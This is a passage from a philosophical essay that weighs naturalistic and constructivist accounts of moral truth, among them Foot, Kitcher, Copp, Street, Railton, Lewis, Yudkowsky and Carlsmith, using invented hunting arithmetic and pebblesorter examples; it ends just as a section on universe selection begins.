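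Martin could still ask why he should do what he has reason to do. Foot answered, in an interview in *Conversations on Ethics* (Voorhoeve 2009), that this question asks for a reason where reasons have come to an end. She seems right, but Martin has a better objection. He can agree that he should do what he has reason to do but deny that his promise gives him a reason. The comparison with foolishness does not settle whether it does, because the foolish man will suffer for what he does and probably regret it, while Martin expects neither to suffer nor to regret breaking his promise.

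McDowell did not conclude that Martin has no reason to keep his promises. He thought that people learn to recognise moral reasons through their upbringing, which gives them what he called a second nature. He also thought that facts about the species cannot prove to an outsider that those reasons are real. Hendley replies that McDowell needs something like Foot's view too. Without it, people might worry that their moral outlook is only a convention, like the rules of a game they could play differently or not at all. Facts about what humans need can show that promising is more than a convention. These facts would help to *justify* honesty to people who already care about living well together, even though Martin could ignore them without contradicting himself.

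A lion that acquired reason would be harder for Foot to deal with. Killing other males' cubs is as characteristic of male lions as hunting in packs is of wolves. Foot could say that a reasoning lion who spared the cubs would be defective, but then it is hard to believe that being good of one's kind is what matters in ethics. Or she could say that a lion with reason has a different way of life and ought to spare them. In that case, the standard seems to depend on reason, and it might apply to any creature that can reason. That would be close to the universal standard that human-centred goodness was supposed to replace.

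Foot would answer that what counts as good reasoning depends on what a creature needs, and that lions and humans need different things. This is plausible when the question is how a lion should spend its time, but less plausible when the question is how it should treat cubs, since they need to stay alive as much as human children do.

### Whether the argument from evolution applies

Foot's view identifies facts that are relative to a species but independent of anyone's attitudes. For example, a human infant dies if its parents abandon it, whereas a turtle hatchling does not need its parents. Street's dilemma does not threaten our knowledge of such facts, because beliefs about what keeps children alive helped our ancestors precisely when those beliefs were true.

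Street's dilemma does threaten the judgement that these facts, rather than facts about rank or the spread of genes, determine what it is to live well as a human being. It also threatens the judgements that childlessness can be a good choice and that hostility to strangers is no part of a good life. Foot's followers defend these judgements by reflecting on human life from within a moral outlook, but Street says this kind of reflection cannot correct for the influence of evolution. Evidence about the effects of lying can show that a particular moral belief is mistaken, but it does not establish what living well consists in.

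Stance-independence raises a further difficulty. On Settegast's reading of Hursthouse, human beings partly determine their own nature by deciding, for reasons, how to live. *Changing Our Nature* (2023) argues that an Aristotelian can accept that human nature changes through history and still hold that ethics is strongly objective. That may be right in the sense that Martin cannot make cheating good by approving of it. But if a good human life depends partly on what people in general would choose after reflection, truths about it are not stance-independent.

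Internet Infidels' *Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism* (2026) offers the view as an example of how morality could have a rational justification even if there is no God. The view can provide that justification to people who want to live well with others and wonder whether honesty is worth the trouble, but it probably cannot give Martin a reason that he would be irrational to ignore. If his neighbours learn the truth about his back, they can see without a theory of the human life form that they have good reason to stop bringing in his hay.

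## Moral rules as what makes human cooperation work

If Martin's neighbours found him out, they would complain about the hay. Several philosophers think an account of morality should start from such complaints. On this view, groups use moral rules to deal with the temptation to leave the work to others. The models of kinship and reciprocity used similar ideas to explain why people *have* moral beliefs. These philosophers go further and claim that facts about what makes cooperation work justify some of those beliefs, or make them true.

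### A rule for sharing meat

Suppose that five hunters live together. Each has a one-in-five chance of killing an antelope on any given day, and one hunter's luck does not affect another's. An antelope provides five portions of meat, which rot overnight. The first portion a person eats in a day is worth 10 units to them, and each further portion is worth 1. (I have invented these figures to keep the arithmetic simple.)

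A hunter who keeps what he kills gets 10 + 4 = 14 on one day in five and nothing on the others, an average of 2.8 a day. If the five hunters divide every antelope equally, they all eat on any day when at least one of them makes a kill, which is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of days. Each hunter still averages one portion a day, but more of these are the first he eats that day, so the average value rises to 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 1 = 7.05.

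Each hunter could do even better by hiding his own kills and taking his share of everyone else's. He would gain four extra portions per kill, or 0.8 a day. But if everyone did this, they would all be back at 2.8. The group therefore needs a rule against hoarding and a way to enforce it.

A rule that hunters share meat works because meat rots, hungry people need it most, and the hunters are rarely all unlucky at once. Sharing water protects nobody if a drought dries up every family's well in the same week. A limit on how much each family draws beforehand would help more.

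Many other rules would work as well as this one. The hunter or the oldest person present could divide the antelope, and the calculation would give the same result as long as each person's share stayed the same.

The calculation also leaves some questions open. A hunter who never failed would average 14 alone but only 10.8 if he shared with the other four, so the rule would not benefit him. The calculation also does not show what the group owes a man too badly injured to hunt again.

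### From rules that work to moral truths

In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, Kitcher (2012) describes ethics as a social technology that people invented and are still improving. He thinks our ancestors lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do, in groups that depended on their members' concern for each other. This concern often failed, for instance when someone ignored a companion's hunger, and the group then had to spend a long time making peace. People gradually learned to hold back from actions that would cause trouble, and they agreed on rules. The first rules were probably to share scarce resources and not to start fights.

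Kitcher offers this history only as a possibility, and in a later lecture, *Ethics as a Human Project*, he says he overemphasised altruism and language. His account of what justifies a rule depends less on history. He counts a change in ethics as progress if it helps ethics perform its functions better, the original function being to remedy failures of altruism. He defines truth in terms of progress, so "Hoarding is wrong" is true if people adopted the rule against hoarding as an improvement and would keep it through all further improvements.

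In Kitcher's view, some ethical questions have no answer because the functions of ethics can conflict. Transport, similarly, should be both fast and safe, but making it faster sometimes makes it less safe. Ethics also came to help people develop their talents, which can conflict with meeting everyone's needs. A hunter who never fails might hunt even better if he could keep more of the meat, but that would leave less for others. Kitcher accepts that two traditions could settle such conflicts differently and keep improving forever without ever agreeing.

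David Copp, whom Street criticised, defines moral truth more directly in his society-centred theory. "Hoarding is wrong" is true if a rule against hoarding belongs to the moral code that would best enable the society to meet its needs and promote its non-moral values. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp gives the example of a society whose members firmly believe that birth control is wrong. They are mistaken if a code that permits it would serve the society's needs better. In 1995 Copp said that the right code was the one a society would be rational to choose. He later preferred a version without rational choice, because the earlier one needed a further argument for its standard of rationality.

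On Copp's theory, an action is wrong relative to a society, much as an object's weight is relative to a gravitational field. Two societies in different circumstances may need different moral codes. For simplicity, Copp sets aside the possibility that several codes would serve the same society equally well, but the meat example suggests that this is common. Perhaps a group must then follow the rules that all the best codes share and may choose the rest.

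In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) say that moral truths are maxims in any set of norms that comes close to producing the most cooperation, with the benefits distributed well enough for the cooperation to last. These truths depend on what people are like and how they live, but not on what anyone thinks they are.

This gives Sterelny and Fraser a reply to Street, who doubted that noticing truths about value would have helped our ancestors survive. If the truth about hoarding is a fact about what keeps a group fed, people who noticed it would have eaten more regularly. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that people could have noticed such facts by seeing how their actions made others feel, or by comparing their own lives with those of people who followed different norms. Groups with better norms might also have prospered and passed them on.

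Sterelny and Fraser do not claim that moral beliefs are very accurate. They compare them to ancient astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of everything but still helped sailors find their way. That astronomy was a better guide than a taboo in some Amazonian tribes, which forbids pregnant women to eat fish that eat other fish. The taboo protects the women from the high levels of toxins in these fish, but it would not help them recognise the same toxins in other food. Moral beliefs are more flexible than the taboo, but elites distort them and people mix them up with superstition. Sterelny and Fraser also think that people came to accept that cruelty is wrong partly because it *is* wrong. That is difficult to test, because sympathy for the victims could explain the change whether or not opposing cruelty improves cooperation.

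David Wong thinks there are several true moralities. According to a review of his book *Natural Moralities* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he holds that morality functions to sustain cooperation and help individuals flourish. Human nature limits which moralities can do this. For example, people are too self-interested for cooperation to rest on pure altruism, so every adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good. But more than one morality can fit within these limits. On his view, a moral claim is true for a group's members if it follows from norms the group accepts and those norms stay within the limits. "The hunter should not divide his own kill" could therefore be true in one group and false in another, while a norm that let everyone hoard would be inadequate in both.

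Wong is mainly interested in more serious disagreements, such as those between traditions that put family and community first and those that put individual rights first. An opponent could say that both traditions apply the same principles to different circumstances. Wong replies that they rank the same values differently, and that nothing in human nature shows that one ranking is correct. His theory has more difficulty with people who belong to several groups. The reviewer imagines a few Confucian families in the individualistic United States, whose values are correct by their own tradition's norms but not by those of the surrounding society. If the theory accounted for every such combination of groups, it might imply a separate morality for each person.

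### Cooperation for bad ends

Suppose three of the hunters have better weapons and take so much of the meat that the other two average only 3 units a day. The two weaker hunters would average 2.8 on their own, so they still have a reason to stay. Sterelny and Fraser say moral rules must be fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive to cooperate. This arrangement gives everyone that incentive, but few people would call it fair.

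Sterelny and Fraser could reply that this arrangement is far from the best. The stronger hunters eat extra portions worth 1 unit each while the others miss first portions worth 10, so equal shares would produce much more total value. But that total counts everyone's meals equally, and the three armed hunters may not care about it. If "fair" means more than "stable", facts about cooperation do not seem to explain what else it means.

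Another reply is that oppression eventually undermines the societies that practise it. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong say that slavery and racism can go unnoticed for some time but poison human relations within a few generations. This is sometimes true, but slavery lasted for centuries in ancient Rome. And even if a slave society could last forever without trouble, most people would still think slavery was wrong.

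Kitcher has a better explanation of why slavery is wrong. He tells the story of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to write the bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but felt uneasy, and after long discussions with other Quakers he spent much of his life campaigning against slavery. Kitcher thinks Woolman started a conversation that eventually led people to see the neglect of slaves' wishes as a failure of altruism. He does not think Woolman discovered a moral fact the way Röntgen discovered X-rays.

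This explanation depends on the original function of ethics. If that function was to prevent the social tension that failures of altruism cause, slave owners who kept their slaves too frightened to resist had dealt with the problem. If it was to remedy failures of altruism whether or not they cause tension, slavery is plainly a failure. But then it is less clear why our ancestors' need to keep the peace should give ethics that function. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, also doubt that there has been as much long-term moral progress as Kitcher's account requires.

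Kitcher also argues that anyone who proposes to ignore large classes of people must say how ethical discussion should go on without them, and that there is no good way to do so. He recommends a discussion in which everyone takes part and adjusts their wishes in response to everyone else's. People who discuss ethics this way will probably not defend slavery, but a slave owner could refuse to do so. The argument should appeal to people who already think that everyone's wishes matter.

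War raises the same problem between groups. If a group drives its neighbours away from a waterhole, its own members may cooperate better than ever and meet all their needs. Kitcher suggests that people first extended moral protection to outsiders in order to trade with them, and Flanagan and colleagues hold that other communities get a say once a community interacts with them. But trade protects only those who have something to sell, and a strong group can ignore what a weak one says. Copp denies that his relativism makes everything permissible, and argues in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* that some actions are wrong without qualification. Breaking a rule that every society needs would be an example, but it is doubtful that every society needs a rule to spare its weaker neighbours.

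*Naturalizing Moral Naturalism* (Isserow 2023) argues that theories of this kind can distinguish perverse codes from legitimate ones in a principled way. Isserow thinks that even powerful people usually have reason to be moral, since they depend on others too. Her example is Elon Musk, whose companies' share prices have fallen after his careless remarks, although she admits that Louis XIV had no such worries. A theory that condemned oppression only when the oppressors had something to lose would miss much of what is wrong with oppression.

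### Whether a rule that works is right

Sterelny and Fraser distinguish between a rule that people have reason to follow and one that improves cooperation. If everyone in a village expects men not to talk to women, a man who does will seem strange and may lose friends. This gives him a reason to conform, but the rule prevents useful cooperation, so it is not a moral truth. The theory can therefore give grounds to condemn many rules that people successfully enforce.

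It is harder to explain why improving cooperation makes a rule *right*. Moore would point out that someone can agree that a rule improves cooperation and still ask whether it is right. As the example of water and H2O showed, this does not prove that improving cooperation and being right are different. But if they are the same, Darwin's intelligent bees are right to kill their brothers. Copp would probably accept this conclusion for hives. He thinks that once we know which code enables a society to meet its needs, we need nothing more to explain that code's authority, though he admits that his short statement of this view is dogmatic.

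Flanagan and colleagues are more cautious. They deny that facts can vindicate morality in the strict sense that Hume ruled out, and say only that moral norms are open to rational discussion. In such a discussion, the facts about meat give anyone who wants everyone in the group to eat an excellent reason to support the rule against hoarding.

### Those with nothing to offer

Hunters could benefit from a rule that they should feed a hunter who can never hunt again, because any of them might be injured tomorrow. This holds even if the injured hunter seems to add nothing to the others' meals. The same reasoning supports caring for the old, since most of the hunters can expect to grow old. It gives them less reason to care for a stranger with the same injury, unless they might one day need help from the stranger's group.

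Future people can neither reward nor punish anyone alive today. Copp's theory can include some of them, because a society outlives its members and has to raise new ones. This supports leaving enough antelopes for the group's grandchildren, but perhaps not for the descendants of its neighbours. Kitcher's ideal discussion includes all human beings, even those not yet born, so somebody has to speak for them. He includes them because he thinks their wishes matter, and this reason doesn't depend on what they can do in return.

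Animals are a harder case. A dog can help with the hunt, but the antelope gains nothing from the hunters' cooperation. A society might need a rule against cruelty to animals because people who torture antelopes tend to become cruel to each other, but that reason leaves out the antelope's suffering. Anyone who thinks the suffering matters in itself needs a reason for the rule that does not depend on human cooperation.

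### Why the free rider should care

A hunter who hides one antelope gains 4 units. If the others find out and expel him, he loses 7.05 − 2.8 = 4.25 units a day. So if he would otherwise stay for more than about three months, even a 1% chance of permanent expulsion outweighs the gain.

This is roughly Isserow's reply to the free rider. She cites evidence that people are fairly good at predicting whether others will cooperate, especially when they know them, and concludes that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. She compares the claim that human beings have reason to be moral with the claim that elephants care for their young, which is true even though elephant mothers in zoos and circuses reject or kill their calves surprisingly often. Unlike Foot, she does not use such generalisations to argue that the exceptions are defective.

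Martin could agree with Isserow about human beings in general, but he may be an exception, since his neighbours have believed him for twenty years. Kitcher asks people who reject ethics altogether what they would put in its place, and reminds them how tense life was without it. But Martin does not want to replace ethics, because he needs his neighbours to stay honest.

Sterelny and Fraser think that evolution has partly solved this problem by making people care about moral rules even when breaking them would pay. Most people feel guilty without calculating first. This explains why few people behave like Martin, but it doesn't give someone who feels no guilt a reason to follow the rules. Copp says that what is moral and what is rational are separate questions. On his view, Martin acts wrongly even if he has no reason to stop. Wong similarly holds that human beings in general must be capable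 of acting on moral reasons, but that a particular person who is unmoved by them need not be irrational. These replies seem right, but they mean that the group's needs do not bind Martin in the way many people expect morality to.

### Which rules any social species would need

Sea turtles do not even look after their young, so they have hardly any cooperation for moral rules to protect. If they became intelligent but kept living this way, these theories would imply that they owed each other little or nothing. Vampire bats are more like the hunters. A bat that finds no blood for a few nights can starve, and others often feed it by regurgitating some of theirs. Intelligent bats would have good reason to adopt a rule about sharing blood, and the same calculation would apply to any intelligent species in their situation.

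Any species whose members gain by cooperating, but can gain more by cheating, will probably need some limit on violence within the group and some way of dealing with cheats. Its rules could still vary widely, including on who belongs to the group. For example, bees could forbid killing members of the hive but not count their brothers as members.

How much a species needs a norm of returning good for good depends on how selfish its members are. The review of Wong's book notes that, according to Mahayana Buddhism, every human being can overcome self-interest completely. If so, even humans could in principle do without the norm. Perfect altruists would still need to agree on who divides the meat, but they wouldn't have to worry about hoarding.

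Other rules depend on more specific facts about humans. Wong argues that people learn to set priorities and act on them partly through close relationships with the people who raise them, so an adequate morality has to support families. A species whose young hatched able to look after themselves might not need such a rule. Even the rule against cruelty might not be universal. Sterelny and Fraser conjecture that people would have judged cruelty differently if cooperation had been possible only with wide support for cruel punishment.

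Flanagan and colleagues accept that no moral rule binds all rational beings regardless of their interests. An intelligent animal that lived alone and was strong enough to take the hunters' antelope would not need their rule against hoarding, so under these theories it would have no reason to leave them the meat. The hunters would still have good reason to drive it away.

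## Goodness as what humans would endorse on reflection

Martin may not care what the valley needs, but he has values of his own. He wants his children to respect him, and he was furious when a dealer sold him mouldy seed. If honesty followed from things he already cares about, he could not dismiss it as somebody else's concern. Several philosophers think that all reasons depend on people's attitudes in roughly this way. On their view, human attitudes cause beliefs about value and also determine which of them are true. The true ones match what people would value after learning the facts and making their values consistent.

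### What follows from a person's own values

Street calls her theory of this kind constructivism. Suppose a woman revises all her judgements about what counts as a reason for what until they fit with each other and with the facts. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. In the version Street sketched in 2006, the woman has a reason to do something if she would judge in reflective equilibrium that she has it. In a later version, a claim about reasons is true if it follows from within the practical point of view, the standpoint of someone who already takes some things to be valuable. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to make this later version more precise in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*.

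Street thinks that accepting some of what follows from a judgment about one's reasons is part of making that judgment. Suppose a man says that he has to be in Rome tonight, knows that he can get there only by plane, and denies that he has any reason to take one. On Street's view, he hasn't really judged that he has to be in Rome, so his denial isn't a strange mistake about reasons.

The theory also allows for more interesting mistakes. Street's example is a man who thinks that belonging to another group is a reason to treat someone worse. He may also think that people deserve to be treated according to what they do, and nobody chooses the group they are born into. If his judgement about outsiders would not survive comparison with his other judgements, his own standard makes it false, even before he makes the comparison.

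Martin's anger at the seed dealer might count against him in the same way. If he thinks the dealer wronged him by cheating, and can find no difference between them that he thinks important, he has to give something up. He could stop cheating, or stop minding when others cheat him. The blog post *constructivism about reasons part 3* (2010) lists three ways Street says a person can respond to such a conflict. They can consult their own sense, often unspoken, of how much one value is worth relative to the other. They can side with the judgement that is more fundamental to them, usually the one that covers more of their life. Or they can accept that they face a dilemma, though Street thinks many apparent dilemmas come from not knowing enough.

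Martin's dislike of cheats probably affects how he trades, whom he trusts and how he raises his children, while his bad back matters for only two weeks a year. If so, he has a reason to help with the harvest, even if he never notices it. He would have no such reason if he would rather put up with mouldy seed than carry hay.

Constructivism avoids Street's dilemma about evolution because it explains value in terms of people's judgements, not the reverse. Natural selection led people to regard broken bones as bad, and that judgement holds up well when they examine it in light of everything else they value. According to Street, that is enough to make broken bones bad, so nobody has to explain how our ancestors detected the badness.

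### Wanting to want

Peter Railton's account of what is good for a person relies more on information. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill far from home and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, character and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie and his longing for milk is a mistake.

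Lonnie-Plus's advice to Lonnie matters here, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. For example, a woman who knew everything would already speak French, so she would not want French lessons for herself, but she could still want her ignorant self to take them.

Railton's account of a person's good resembles the definition Moore rejected, on which the good is what we desire to desire. But Railton offers it as a discovery about what a person's good consists in, like the discovery that water is H2O, so it can be true even if we can still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. The account covers only what is good for one person. For moral rightness, Railton used a different test, roughly what it would be rational to do if everybody's interests counted equally.

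David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He thought that to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means picturing as vividly as possible what it would be like for it to happen. A young man who values dying in battle may be thinking of a statue and a weeping crowd. If he would stop valuing it after vividly imagining several hours in a ditch with a stomach wound, then on Lewis's account he is wrong to value it now, even if he already knows the facts about stomach wounds.

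Lewis's "we" refers to the speaker and people like the speaker. If all humans would value the same things after fully imagining them, those things are good for all of them. Otherwise, his theory makes value relative to different groups of people.

None of these theories allows for a mistake that would survive perfect reflection. Street gives the example of Ann, who would want to want a long life if she were fully informed. On Railton's account, a long life is part of Ann's good. Suppose Ann then changes so much that she would no longer want this, however much she knew. On Railton's account, a long life is then no longer part of her good, and she has not overlooked anything. This may be acceptable for Ann, who might have good grounds for preferring a short life, but it is harder to accept that people who would endorse murder after perfect reflection would not be mistaken.

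### Fixing the word "good"

If the good is whatever people would approve of on reflection, a drug in the water supply could make murder good. The drug would only have to make everyone approve of murder, so firmly that no amount of information or thought would change their minds. Almost everyone finds this conclusion absurd, and some philosophers have tried to avoid it while still basing goodness mainly on human attitudes.

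Units of length illustrate the idea. Suppose a kingdom defines a foot as the length of the king's foot on the day of his coronation. A seven-foot door does not become shorter if the king's foot later swells, because his foot only determined which length the word refers to. Similarly, our actual attitudes might determine which features of the world "good" refers to. Those features would then make things good however our attitudes later changed. Philosophers call this move rigidifying.

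Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build machines that do what is right, developed a view of this kind in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He says that his word "right" stands for a set of questions too large for anyone to write out, including whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and whether justice was done. The set also includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them, so his present opinions only approximate what is right.

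Yudkowsky then imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. It would still be wrong for him to kill anyone, because one of the questions is whether anyone died, and none of them is about what he wants that day. Likewise, if everyone else took the pill too, murder would still be wrong, and people would have stopped caring about what is right.

In another piece from that year, Yudkowsky tells a story about creatures whose great passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, but the creatures have never thought of prime numbers and judge heaps by intuition. A pebblesorter might accept a heap of 91 as correct until somebody laid it out in 7 rows of 13. Whether a number is prime does not depend on what any pebblesorter thinks, even though hardly anyone else would care about the heaps. Yudkowsky thinks rightness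 is similar, in that only minds like ours care about it, but there are facts about it that we can get wrong.

He uses the same idea to answer Moore. On his view, asking why happiness is good is like asking why 4 = 4, because happiness is already part of what "good" stands for. A defender could add that the question feels open because nobody can survey everything the word stands for. This explanation is reasonable, but it would apply equally well to a pebblesorter who wondered why prime heaps are correct.

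Lewis considered rigidifying but thought it mostly made the worry harder to express. Once people have fixed the meaning of "right" by their actual attitudes, they can no longer say that murder would have been right if their attitudes had been different. But they can still say that, with different attitudes, they would have called murder "right" and felt just as sure of themselves.

### Two communities and one word

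Street makes a related objection. Two neighboring kingdoms can each define the foot by their own king. If a surveyor from one says that a door is seven feet high and a surveyor from the other says that it is six, neither has measured it badly. Similarly, the pebblesorters can fix the meaning of "good" by what *they* actually care about. When they say that prime heaps are good and humans say that they aren't, both are right in their own language, so they don't really disagree. Nothing apart from the two sets of attitudes makes one use of the word better than the other. Street therefore does not count the view as realism, even though it implies that murder would stay wrong whatever anyone came to think.

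Timothy Williamson replies, in the book that Clarke-Doane discusses, that both communities might be stating truths that do not depend on minds. This seems correct. A heap of 97 pebbles contains a prime number of pebbles, and a murder kills someone, whatever anyone values. But as Street argued, human attitudes still determine which of these truths humans call truths about goodness.

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of Street's objection. It shows that fixing the meaning of "right" does not produce a universal standard, but he never said that it did. *The Meaning of Right* says that no morality could persuade every possible mind. For example, no moral argument would move a mind that wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips.

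The Moral Twin Earth argument, which the example of the thinking turtles illustrated, is a bigger problem for him because it suggests that the two communities really do disagree. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised it against philosophers who think "good" refers to things in the same way "water" does. Bloomfield (2003), in *The Rules of "Goodness"*, explains it with a Twin Earth where people speak what sounds like our language. Suppose that what produces the most happiness governs the use of "good" on Earth, while acting from duty governs it on Twin Earth. The word would then name something different on each planet, yet an Earthling and a Twin who argue about whether it is good to break a promise to make people happier do seem to disagree.

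By contrast, if the lakes on Twin Earth contained some other clear liquid, visitors from Earth would conclude that the Twins use "water" for something else, and nobody would argue about it. Bloomfield notes that similar problems arise for Copp, for Michael Smith, and for theories that tie goodness to how certain observers actually respond, and Yudkowsky's view seems just as vulnerable.

Suppose the pebblesorters land on Earth and start breaking up a hospital because its gravel would complete a heap of 7,919. They know the patients will die, and the doctors can check that 7,919 is prime. Neither side has any false beliefs for the other to correct, yet they clearly disagree about what to do with the hospital. When the pebblesorters call the demolition good, they are deciding in favour of it as well as describing it, and the doctors are deciding against it.

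If this explanation is right, the two sides can disagree without either having missed a fact, so Moral Twin Earth does not show that there is a universal standard. It does suggest that a theory explaining only which property the word "good" names leaves out much of what the word is for.

Bloomfield models goodness on health instead of water. What is healthy for a cat may not be healthy for a dog, but both are matters of fact. Similarly, both communities may be right if the Twins differ from us in some way that matters to how they should live. Otherwise, at least one of them is mistaken. This is attractive for thinking turtles, whose young are different from ours. It helps less if the Twins have human bodies and needs but care more about duty than happiness. Bloomfield would then have to explain what makes one side mistaken, and appealing to human flourishing raises Foot's problem of deciding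 which facts about human beings count.

### A perfectly consistent sadist

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose values are completely consistent. He knows all the facts and can picture his victims' agony in detail, and that agony is what he enjoys. If a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own values, this Caligula has reason to torture people and no reason to stop.

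Street accepts that Gibbard's Caligula, whose cruelty conflicts with none of his other values, is not making a mistake, and argues that this is less shocking than it sounds. The real Roman emperor presumably wanted other things too, such as affection or the admiration of his troops, and he may well have been wrong about what followed from his own values. To imagine someone whose cruelty conflicts with nothing else he values, we have to remove so much ordinary psychology that he begins to resemble an alien. We may feel confident that he is making a mistake because we are picturing a human being. On Street's theory, the rest of us also have excellent reasons to lock him up.

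This reply works fairly well for the case of a sadist with no other concerns, but there are more ordinary cases. Suppose a man adores his sister and enjoys tormenting strangers. He is consistent as long as he thinks his sister matters and strangers don't. If someone persuades him that there is no important difference between her and strangers, he could become consistent again by being kind to strangers, but also by no longer being kind to his sister. So making values consistent does not always make them better in anyone else's view.

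The theory can also give people too few reasons. It implies that the father who does not care whether his child lives may have no reason to pull the child out of a river, although most people would say he has a very strong reason and is ignoring it. Yudkowsky can at least say that what this father does is wrong, because he judges it by whether the child lived, not by what the father wants. But the father can agree that it is wrong in that sense and still ask why he should care, as Martin could in response to Foot.

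Fixing the meaning of "right" therefore improves what we can say about Caligula, but it gives us nothing more to say to him. I doubt any theory based on attitudes can do better. A realist who believes in a universal standard could tell him that he is mistaken about what he has reason to do, though there is little reason to think this would stop him.

Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections to the supposed strengths of Street's theory. One supposed strength is that the theory allows people to be mistaken about value without assuming that anything in particular is valuable. The case of the sadist with a sister shows why this is difficult. If the theory assumes nothing about what is valuable, it provides no basis for favoring the outcome in which he is kinder to strangers. If it assumes that consistency should always take priority, a man who would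 rather keep both his cruelty and his principles can ask why it should.

### Where reflection ends

So far, the theories have all assumed that there is such a thing as what a person would value on reflection. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is always a single answer. One of his examples is a man called Giovanni, who believes three things:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
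- It is permissible to buy an expensive suit when the money could have saved a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Giovanni cannot consistently keep all three beliefs, but he can keep any two. If he starts from his verdict about the drowning child and the lack of a difference between the two cases, he will conclude that he should not have bought the suit. If he starts from his verdict about the suit and the lack of a difference, he will conclude that he may let the child drown. If he starts from both verdicts, he will conclude that there must be a difference. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third belief. But someone who tended to hold on to whatever they accepted first could reach any of the three results, depending on the order in which they happened to read different books.

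More information may not settle what someone would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on him too. If reflection includes reading the novel, he will become an egoist and think the book enlightened him. If it doesn't, he will remain an altruist and think he avoided being brainwashed. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, who wants the arguments that would move him to count towards what is right, but not the pill. Both would change what he wants, so he needs a way to tell them apart. He cannot say that arguments lead to the truth about value while pills don't, because on his view that truth is partly determined by where the arguments would lead.

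A person could let their present self decide what counts as good reflection, but Carlsmith points out that people are often as confused about this as about everything else. It is also unclear why their preferences about how to reflect should have so much authority. Suppose a woman wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Most of us would say her better self is the one without the spite, but her wish about the desire is still only another desire. Some people would also happily choose a way of reflecting that kept them ignorant forever.

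Letting one's improved self decide what is good is circular, because the improved self is what needs defining. This standard is also far too permissive. Someone whom a cult has brainwashed into loving paperclips will probably endorse the brainwashing, since they believe it showed them the value of paperclips.

A further difficulty is whether the improved self is still the same person in any sense that matters. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that has all the information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. It can explain why to the present Carlsmith only by comparing it to abstract jazz, and it says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Perhaps it sees something marvellous that he can't, or perhaps it went wrong along the way and has become as foreign to him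 as a pebblesorter. If things are valuable for him because he would value them on reflection, one of these has to be true, but it is hard to say what could make it true.

If nearly all the ways in which someone could reasonably reflect lead away from a certain value, that is a good reason for them to give it up, even if those ways of reflecting disagree about much else. A man who loves taking his puppy to the park is mistaken if the puppy is really an unconscious robot, and almost any way of reflecting would reveal the mistake. Carlsmith also thinks that hardly any of his possible improved selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Such agreement is enough for most ordinary criticism of people's values.

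When reflection could lead to different endpoints, Carlsmith thinks that people have to choose between them, and that the choice helps make them who they are. A friend of his was upset that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to obey such a self. Street also leaves room for choosing for no reason at all, perhaps even in coming to value anything, which the *constructivism about reasons part 3* post calls radical choice. Carlsmith and Street both seem right that people can refuse to follow their ideal selves. But if they can, what they would value on reflection is very good advice and not quite the standard that makes their values true.

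### What people have in common

Some constructivists hope to derive agreement from the nature of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes the Kantian version, on which moral obligations come from what rationality requires and so bind all rational beings. If Korsgaard or another Kantian could show this, Caligula and the pebblesorters would be inconsistent after all. Street denies that valuing things commits anyone to particular values. The example of the man with the sister supports Street, since merely having values doesn't seem to determine which of them he should extend.

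Without the Kantian argument, whether people agree depends on the attitudes they start with. On these theories, human nature causes many of them, and those attitudes, after reflection, make claims about value true. Yudkowsky hopes for a lot of overlap among people whose brains work in the usual way. If three people find a pie, all of them will think of giving each person a third. If one of them is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, Yudkowsky says that a third each is still the fair division, and that the psychopath may be impossible to persuade.

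The pie is an easy case because none of the three baked it or is hungrier than the others. The experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other shows how quickly people's ideas of fairness diverge when their situations differ. Reflection would probably remove some of this disagreement, since each player can notice that their view suits them. Almost all parents would still want to protect their children after any amount of thought, because they descend from ancestors who cared for their young. On Street's theory, it is therefore true for those parents that they should protect their children.

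Reflection is much less likely to lead everyone to rank their values the same way. Two sisters could learn all the facts, imagine every consequence and remove every inconsistency, and still disagree about whether to report their brother to the police. Street's theory would then imply that one sister has most reason to report him and the other has most reason not to.

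## Whether selection among universes could supply a universal standard

The two sisters could settle their disagreement about their brother if there were a universal standard for weighing family against honesty. Human attitudes do not seem to provide one, and neither do facts about the human species or what keeps human groups together. Some physicists have suggested that universes themselves evolve by selection. If so, this process might give universes and everything in them a purpose, which would apply to humans, turtles and bees alike.

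### How universes might evolve

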